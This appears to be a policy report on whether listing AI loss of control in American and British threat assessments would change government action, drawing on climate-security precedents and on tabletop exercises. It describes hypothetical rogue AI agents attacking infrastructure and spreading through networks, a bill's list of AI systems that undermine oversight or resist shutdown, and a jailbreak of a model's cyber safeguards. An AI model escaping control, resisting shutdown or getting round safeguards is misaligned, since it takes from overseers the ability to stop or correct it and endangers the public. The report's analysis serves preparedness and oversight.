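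The 2021 estimate came from the White House. President Biden had asked for it in an executive order, and ODNI (2021) described it as the first National Intelligence Estimate on climate change. The National Intelligence Council's *Climate Change and International Responses Increasing Challenges to US National Security* (2021) contains three main judgments about the period to 2040:

- Countries will argue more about who should cut emissions and who should pay, and will compete for the minerals and technologies that clean energy needs.
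- Physical changes will probably aggravate disputes across borders, for example over Arctic resources, water and migration, especially after 2030.
- Developing countries will suffer most, with a greater chance of instability and possibly internal conflict.

The analysts gave a separate confidence level for each step of their argument. They adopted government scientists' high confidence in global temperature projections and moderate confidence in regional projections of extreme weather. They had moderate confidence in their own estimate of how quickly countries would give up fossil fuels. They had only low to moderate confidence in the step that mattered most to the reader, how these changes would affect American security, because the effects depended on what people and governments decided to do.

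Good science made the early steps more certain, but human behaviour remained uncertain. The estimate covered only effects abroad, leaving out the homeland and military bases, where the damage would have been easiest to measure.

### Removal in 2025

Climate change had been a regular subject of the annual threat assessments for years before the 2025 edition omitted it. *2025 Annual Threat Assessment First in Over A Decade to Omit Climate* (Sikorsky, 2025) quotes the 2009 edition, in which the agencies acknowledged that climate change was not traditionally seen as a threat but said it would affect Americans in major ways. The agencies continued to cover it during President Trump's first term. In 2018 they warned that warming, pollution, biodiversity loss and water scarcity were likely to fuel discontent and "possibly upheaval", and the 2019 edition had a section on the environment and climate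 change. The 2024 edition mentioned climate nine times.

The March 2025 Annual Threat Assessment did not mention climate change, even in a passage on Russia and the Arctic. According to Mother Jones' *Senator Grills Tulsi Gabbard on Omission of Climate From Annual Threat Assessment* (2025), Senator Angus King, an independent who had sat on the intelligence committee for more than twelve years, asked Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, whether climate change had "been solved". Gabbard replied that the assessment focused on the most extreme and critical direct threats, and that being aware of the environment was "a given". King asked repeatedly whether she had told the drafters to leave climate change out, and she eventually answered, "I don't recall giving that instruction."

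Four years earlier, King had asked Gabbard's predecessor, Avril Haines, similar questions. She agreed "without question" that warming raised security concerns, according to a press release from the Office of Senator Angus King (2021).

The agencies do not apply Gabbard's rule strictly, since their March 2026 edition covers armed conflicts around the world that "may" pose a threat to American interests. Strictly applied, the rule would exclude climate change, because Fingar said in 2008 that its main effects on the United States would be indirect. Axios' *Climate change taken off spy agencies' global threat list* (2025) attributes the omission to the new administration's priorities, which is the more convincing explanation because the evidence about the climate had not weakened.

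The 2026 edition still has no heading for climate, but two consequences of climate change have returned to the assessment. The agencies mention extreme weather as a cause of migration under border security. They also discuss Arctic shipping lanes that are becoming "more accessible" under competition with Russia and China, without mentioning the warming that is melting the ice.

No law prevented the removal. The requirement Congress passed after the officers' report covered defence planning and did not oblige the intelligence agencies to keep climate change in their annual assessment.

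### A British assessment that nobody claimed

On 20 January 2026 the British government published *Global biodiversity loss, ecosystem collapse and national security*, a 14-page assessment of a related danger, the loss of species and the collapse of ecosystems such as rainforests and coral reefs. The analysts combined two methods that officials usually keep separate. They described a reasonable worst-case scenario, as in the National Risk Register, and attached the likelihood terms and confidence ratings of an intelligence assessment.

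British analysts judged with high confidence that every critical ecosystem was on a path to collapse. With low confidence, they judged there was a "realistic possibility" that some would start to collapse from 2030. On the British scale, that phrase means a chance of about 40 to just under 50 per cent, whereas an American analyst would have to call a 42 per cent chance "unlikely". They also thought Britain, which imports 40 per cent of its food, would probably be unable to maintain food security if countries began to compete for supplies.

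The two methods do not fit together perfectly. Mary Creagh, a junior environment minister, told MPs in June that the assessment "does not make predictions", according to Hansard's *Global Biodiversity Loss and Ecosystem Collapse* (2026). That fairly describes a worst-case scenario, but the key judgments include explicit probabilities about the future. The confidence ratings are also inconsistent, as the analysts rated their judgment about coral reefs in South East Asia low in one place and medium in another.

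RUSI's *We Need to Talk About Ecosystem Collapse* says that the assessment was due in October 2025 and that Downing Street reportedly delayed it. Ruth Chambers of the environmental think tank Green Alliance then requested it under freedom of information rules. In Green Alliance's *The national security assessment on ecosystem collapse is a government wake-up call* (2026), Chambers writes that officials first refused on national security grounds. She asked them to review the decision. On the day the review was due, they published the assessment without alerting journalists, so they did not have to defend the refusal.

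Chambers also cites a report in The Times that a fuller version exists. That version apparently warned that people fleeing ecological damage in Africa and Asia could contribute to "more polarised and populist politics in the UK". At a July hearing, recorded in the Environmental Audit Committee's *National security assessment and COP-17* (2026), the chair complained that The Times and ITV had seen the fuller version while officials had refused to show it to the committee, even in confidence. An environment department official confirmed that the timing of publication was directly linked to the information request.

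The MPs also failed to find out who was responsible for the document. The Cabinet Office declined to appear and told them it was an environment department publication. Creagh called it a cross-government assessment that did not belong to any single department. BBC's *Nature loss is a national security risk, intelligence group warns* reports that the Joint Intelligence Committee, a group of senior intelligence and policy officials, had put it together. The dispute matters because a department that doesn't accept a warning as its own is unlikely to take responsibility for acting on it.

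### What the entries changed

The Pentagon's review was supposed to influence spending. Erickson, in an article on climate in Pentagon policy, describes it as a document that sets the military's priorities. Some evidence suggests it changed plans. According to Inside Climate News' *U.S. Defense Review Boosts Case for National Climate Action*, a stronger force for natural disasters was one of the two main climate initiatives in 2010. In 2013, Roll Call's *Defense Department Fights Climate Change on Two Fronts* said that perhaps no agency had embraced adaptation as enthusiastically as the Pentagon.

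The Pentagon did less to prepare its bases for climate change than its reputation suggested. In the 2010 draft, officials said the department must assess the effects of climate change at all its installations. Four years later they were still promising that they "will complete" such an assessment, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon warns of climate change ‘threat multipliers’*. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2014 that base officials rarely proposed adaptation projects. The armed services did not consider adaptation when they ranked construction projects for funding, so the mention of rising seas in national strategy did not help an official get funding for a higher sea wall.

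In 2018 the Military Expert Panel, another group of retired officers, wrote in *Sea Level Rise and the US Military's Mission* that "we must do more to address these risks, and do it soon". It is hard to tell how much of the progress by then was due to the official documents, because storms were damaging bases over the same period and would have forced some spending anyway.

The effect on intelligence work is clearer. Congress set up the Climate Security Advisory Council, which connects the intelligence agencies with government scientists, and the scientists reviewed the technical content of the 2021 estimate. In 2008 Fingar had asked for better regional climate models and a better understanding of how societies react to stress. But in 2021 the analysts still had trouble connecting climate, weather and social models, and they gave this as a reason for their low to moderate confidence.

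In Britain the assessment has so far led mainly to new groups and studies. In June, the UK government's *UK launches first ever taskforce to strengthen climate security* (2026) announced a panel of security, military and academic experts chaired by the climate and security ministers. Creagh told MPs the panel was time-limited. The Ministry of Defence says it is integrating the assessment into its planning. According to a summary of a July letter from Creagh by Beyond the Vote (2026), the government was seeking bids for a three-year research programme on indicators and early warning.

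When MPs pressed Creagh on what the government was doing, she listed an environmental plan from December, a land use plan from March and money for endangered species. She said ministers had not waited for the assessment before acting. If so, these policies are not evidence that the assessment changed anything. *Biodiversity loss, ecosystem collapse and UK national security* (2026), from the campaign group Green Alliance, calls on the government to go further by adding an entry on ecosystem collapse to the National Security Risk Assessment and producing an action plan with named ministers, deadlines and budgets.

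### Secrecy, migrants and soldiers

Critics of securitisation had warned that labelling an issue a security threat would lead to secrecy and exceptional measures. They were right about secrecy. American officials classified the 2008 assessment even though its analysts had relied on public sources, and British officials initially cited national security to withhold a document about rainforests and food.

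Predictions that calling climate change a security threat would lead to exceptional measures were mostly wrong. More often, the label changed too little. Department of Defense slides on the 2010 defense review state that the department did not lead the government's work on climate change, and its main tasks were protecting its own property and preparing for disaster relief.

The security documents, however, tended to present migrants as the danger. The retired officers expected pressure on the United States and Europe to accept large numbers of refugees. Fingar told Congress that receiving countries would worry about migrants carrying infectious diseases. After American officials lost interest in climate change itself, the 2026 assessment still listed bad weather as a possible cause of migration to the border, but left out that the weather is getting worse and what anyone could do about it.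 A security entry on AI could similarly narrow until it covered only a rival country's systems.

### What AI assessors could copy

Several of the steps would be easy to repeat. A group of retired officers could study loss of control next year, and would be more credible than AI companies because they would have no models to sell. Congress could use a short clause in a defence act to require the Pentagon to consider the subject without prescribing a conclusion, which is how climate change got into the 2010 review despite the army's unease. Intelligence analysts could base an assessment on published tests and incident reports, and could publish it with low confidence in its main conclusion, as they nearly did in 2021.

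The phrase "threat multiplier" is less useful, because it fits AI misuse but not loss of control. The retired officers used the idea to argue for a separate entry, but Klippenstein uses it to argue against one.

Scientific agreement is harder to reproduce for AI. In 2021 the analysts set aside two "small minority" views, that climate change does not exist and that it is a near-term threat to humanity's existence. Doing the same for AI would mean excluding some of the field's most respected researchers, whether analysts sided with LeCun or with Bengio. The International AI Safety Report could serve as a common source of facts, but it cannot offer anything like a mid-range projection that holds for 20 years whatever people do, because AI developers' decisions can change the outlook within months.

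Rising seas also threatened the Pentagon's own bases, and engineers could measure that risk before the damage happened. The closest equivalent for AI loss of control is the AI already running on military networks. If an agent there ignored its instructions and disrupted supplies, commanders would have a reason to act whatever they thought about superintelligence. Testing can reveal some of that danger in advance, though less reliably than a survey can show that a runway is low enough to flood.

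## Whether a listing would change what governments do

No government has faced a national emergency involving an AI system that nobody could control, so the best evidence of what officials would need in one comes from simulated crises. Players wanted some things that an entry in a threat assessment or risk register could provide, and many others that would require money, equipment or agreements with companies. Officials can also act without an entry. In June 2026 the American government forced a company to withdraw two AI models without publicly citing any threat assessment.

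### An attack with no known culprit

RAND ran the most relevant exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Players acted as members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president (Smith, Boudreaux et al., *Infinite Potential*, 2025). Each two-hour session had two turns and needed no preparation.

In the first turn, a cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the computers that run water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and reports of similar attacks arrive from around the world. A week later in the scenario, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through systems worldwide and are taking over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

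In every session, players argued over who was behind the first attack, because the best response to one culprit ruled out the best response to another.

| Suspected attacker | Response that players favoured | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
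| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agent from spreading | Essential partner |

Players also became more willing to take aggressive measures when they did not know whether more attacks were coming. A wrong guess in the first turn could therefore have led to conflict with the country whose help they needed a week later.

Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as better protecting critical infrastructure and military communications, and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. In the second turn, every group wanted to attack the AI agents but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. Every group also wanted a back channel to China that diplomats had set up before the crisis.

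The players did not know which of their own country's infrastructure was most vulnerable, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They were unsure whether the government could shut down the riskiest systems without shutting down everything, or how much a shutdown would harm the economy. They would have had to rely on the owners of the affected networks to find out what the agents were doing. In two sessions, players discussed what to tell the public and disagreed about whether civilians should destroy devices that might be dangerous.

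The sessions are better evidence about gaps in preparation than about what a real president would do. Current or former officials filled only 17 of the 50 places, and analysts filled the rest. The third session had one official among its 12 players, while the fourth consisted entirely of officials. The researchers also encouraged the players' interest in attribution by withholding the culprit's identity and then asking who was responsible.

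### What an entry would have added

An entry on loss of control would have been most useful in the first turn, when the players had to think of possible culprits. Suppose an official puts the chance that China was responsible at 70 per cent, terrorists at 25 and a rogue AI at 5. The official then learns that the attack also damaged Chinese power stations, which the official would expect in 5 per cent of attacks by China, 50 per cent of attacks by terrorists and 90 per cent of attacks by a rogue AI. The chance of a rogue AI rises to about 22 per cent, which is high enough to justify calling the AI companies. An official who had never considered a rogue AI would be 78 per cent sure that terrorists were responsible and would have no reason to call.

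A paragraph in the annual threat assessment might prompt officials to consider loss of control, but it would not give them a way to shut down particular robots, a backup for the banking system or a contact in Beijing. A British register entry would go further, because a department would have to list what responders need, though someone would still have to fund it.

Smith and colleagues plan to rerun the scenario with changes, such as letting players trace the attack quickly. Researchers could test the effect of a listing in the same way, by giving half the groups a one-page assessment of loss of control beforehand and recording how soon each group considered that possibility. They would need far more than four sessions, because groups differ so much in experience.

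### No plan and no threshold

The Institute for Security and Technology ran two exercises to test a suspicion that policymakers knew little about loss of control. In one, held in Washington on 8 April 2025, players represented bodies such as the CIA, the State Department and the Chinese government. They received ambiguous intelligence about a possible incident at an AI company. The organisers then added signs of foreign interference and a possible Chinese breakthrough to artificial general intelligence.

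The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) quotes one attendee, Peter Huang, who found that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these events. Huang also doubted that anyone could write a plan covering them all, which is an argument for preparing one or two specific scenarios, as British officials do for other emergencies. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues concluded from the two exercises that there was "a very real knowledge and perception gap". This is the organisers' impression, and they published no measurements to support it, but RAND's players also complained that the United States had not made plans.

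*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three later sessions, in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 serving senior officials. The officials played cabinet members whose government had funded an AI model that criminals were now using for cyberattacks. In the second turn, another developer released an equally capable model that anyone could download, so the government could no longer limit the damage by putting pressure on one company.

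This was a misuse scenario, but two of the difficulties would also arise in a loss of control. The officials spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, because nobody had agreed on a threshold in advance. They also had to rely on the developer's account of how dangerous its model was, and admitting that the model was dangerous would have embarrassed the government that had paid for it. A risk register entry could help with the first difficulty if it included a threshold for when an incident becomes an emergency. Addressing the second requires government experts who can test models themselves.

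RAND Europe's 2025 study of preparedness also found that this threshold is missing for loss of control. According to RAND, detection depends mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, and outsiders check few of the results. Containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices, so a government that spends the first day debating whether it has an emergency could lose its best chance to end it. RAND recommends that developers write procedures for escalating incidents and rehearse them regularly, and that governments consider mandatory reporting, protect whistleblowers at AI companies and track computing resources.

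The British government commissioned this work and later began planning for incidents with AI agents, even though its national risk register had no entry on loss of control. An entry would still make it easier for Parliament to ask whether the preparations are finished.

### Duties in law

Governments did not act on many pandemic warnings, so advocates of an entry on loss of control have good reason to want it backed by a legal duty. A clause in an annual defence or intelligence act, like the earlier one on climate change, would need to name the subject, the responsible agency and a deadline. Officials might still not comply fully, since presidents have issued national security strategies far less often than the law requires.

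Congress is considering a bill that could give duties to both the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. The 8 December text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes the year's Intelligence Authorization Act as one of its nine divisions. Vance (2026) reported in *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* that AI was among the House Intelligence Committee's priorities when it approved its version of the intelligence act in July. But making AI a priority can mean using more of it, and the defence part of the December bill contains a pilot programme for automated tools that protect the data in AI systems, which is a much narrower task than assessing loss of control.

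A separate Senate bill would direct the defense secretary to set reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, October 2026). The bill covers commercial models that the department already uses. Reports on those models could help officials who treat AI as an insider risk, but they would give little warning about an unreleased model that escapes from its developer.

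The Hawley and Blumenthal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would deal with loss of control by name and might require the Department of Energy to evaluate incidents. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, its broad definition covers an AI system that does any of the following:

- acts against human instructions or breaks established rules
- changes its safety constraints without permission
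- operates beyond its intended scope, or pursues goals its designers did not intend
- undermines oversight or attempts to shut it down
- behaves unpredictably in some other way that harms humanity.

Only the fourth item comes close to the International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control. The others include many ordinary faults. If a million AI agents each completed 100 tasks a day and broke a rule in one task out of 10,000, there would be 10,000 incidents a day to evaluate. The senators could solve this by setting a minimum level of harm or by limiting evaluations to cases in which operators had trouble stopping the system.

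The proposal was still a bill in February 2026, when Tkeshelashvili and colleagues described it. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, the senators will have to reintroduce it. The bill's main advantage over an entry in a threat assessment is that it would require officials to examine evidence from particular incidents, which is harder to do in a one-sentence entry.

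Other bills focus on informing Congress about incidents. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* describes the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and committees after receiving a report of a serious incident. California, New York and the European Union already require incident reports. But The Future Society's *AI Security Policy* points out that "reporting is not response", and that no federal plan covers what should happen when an AI system crosses a dangerous threshold. The Future Society campaigns for such plans, but the players in the exercises found the same problem.

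Unlike the American threat assessment, China's national emergency plan gives officials a task, because it lists AI security among the areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention". *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) takes this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophes. But without a loss-of-control scenario, a provincial official would have little idea what to monitor.

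### Pressure from Parliament

In Britain, members of Parliament have so far obtained answers from the government but little legislation. The 2025 speech by McCallum, the head of MI5, gave Lord Fairfax an official warning to quote, and a minister could not easily dismiss its source as an alarmist. A register entry would also give members an official warning to quote, and it would identify a department to question.

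Legislation has been slower. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, and repeated the promise in that year's King's Speech. By December 2025 Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, was telling MPs that she was considering specific areas rather than "a big all-encompassing bill". Chi Onwurah, chair of the committee that questioned Kendall, said its members would hold Kendall to her commitment to legislate. The House of Lords Library reported in its briefing for Lord Fairfax's January 2026 debate that the government had still not published an AI safety bill.

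A named lead department might speed this up, although, as the pandemic showed, it would also need authority over other departments in an emergency.

### The order of 2 June

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to develop secret tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency would use the tests to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licensing system.

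The order does not mention loss of control or refer to an intelligence threat assessment. Trump justified it by the need to innovate and to protect computer networks and American technology from adversaries. But unlike an entry in a threat assessment, the order sets deadlines and requires an official to make a particular decision. If the tests also covered an agent's ability to copy itself or resist shutdown, the same process could provide early evidence about loss of control.

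Trump also issued a memorandum that month on how security agencies should use AI, again acting without a threat-assessment entry on loss of control. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* that the memorandum directed the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to build "deep, proactive" relationships with leading AI companies. These relationships could give analysts some of the information about American developers that they cannot legally collect in secret.

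### Two models withdrawn

Ten days after the executive order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company said it had to disable both models for everyone, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

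The government did not publish the order or its reasons. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter cited national security authorities without detailing the concern. The company believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, for Fable 5. Those safeguards were meant to stop users from reaching the hacking abilities of Mythos, the model on which Fable was built. Anthropic said the technique was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular set of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which the company said other public models could also find.

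Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but other accounts describe the same type of danger. DW reported that officials had identified vulnerabilities that could let people misuse the technology. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* attributed the decision to a jailbreak report that apparently came from Amazon, and criticised the lack of formal testing or agreed thresholds. The stated concern was therefore misuse, and nobody claimed that either model had escaped or resisted its operators.

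The legal basis was also improvised. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* considers the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 the most likely authority. The Commerce Department regularly uses that law to send companies private letters restricting particular exports, such as chip sales to certain Chinese buyers, but it had never sent one this broad. A Harvard Law Review essay points out that in May 2025 the administration withdrew a rule that would have created a clearer legal category for AI models.

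Some observers suspected a different motive, because the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models. Others thought the company had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. The secrecy makes it impossible to tell how much weight officials gave the jailbreak.

There is no public sign that an intelligence threat assessment played a part. The closest thing to one came at the end of the dispute, when Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, withdrew the controls on 30 June and cited an evaluation of "diversion risks" by the department's export control bureau, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion means that a product reaches people or uses the government has not approved. Such an evaluation covers who might obtain a model, and would not normally cover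 what the model might do by itself.

Cyber Security News (2026) reports that the government allowed a small group of approved organisations to use Mythos again on 26 June. To get the remaining controls lifted, Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious activity involving the models, and work with the government on future releases. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Officials obtained these commitments in under three weeks, without a new law or an entry in any published list of threats.

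### Speed without preparation

The episode is strong evidence that a government can act on an AI danger that its main threat assessment does not list, but weaker evidence that it would handle a loss of control well. Commerce officials were dealing with a company that obeyed within hours and could switch off the models. Export controls would have no effect on copies of an agent already running on stolen accounts abroad. The ban also shut out Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might be the people best able to fix a dangerous model.

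The policies that followed were hardly more open. In early August the administration finished the voluntary framework that Trump had ordered, but it reportedly declined to publish the document. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a source who said the framework depends on companies' wish to stay in the government's "good graces", a motive that would not influence Chinese developers. On 29 September the White House announced another executive order, on "super intelligence", and an accord with the industry. Robles (2026), *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president prefers working with AI companies to regulating them.

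The first proposals in Congress to deal with escaped agents also came after a specific incident. About a month after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was trying to add rules on containing AI models to a bill called the FRONTIER Act (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Years of general warnings had not produced a specific legislative proposal as quickly.

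Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) argues that lasting rules seldom come from foresight and that governments more often agree on them after a failure. Its examples are nuclear safety norms after Chernobyl, new banking rules after the financial crisis of 2007–08, and stronger cyber authorities after the WannaCry attacks of 2017. Governments survived each of these failures and could correct their mistakes, but they might not have that opportunity after a severe loss of control over AI.

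Smaller loss-of-control incidents will probably happen, and a listing in a threat assessment could be most useful in the weeks after one. Legislators under pressure tend to write rules for the incident they have just seen, such as better isolation for test environments. If officials had already described a worse case, set a threshold for an emergency and chosen a lead department, Congress or Parliament could use the sudden attention to fund preparation for that case instead.
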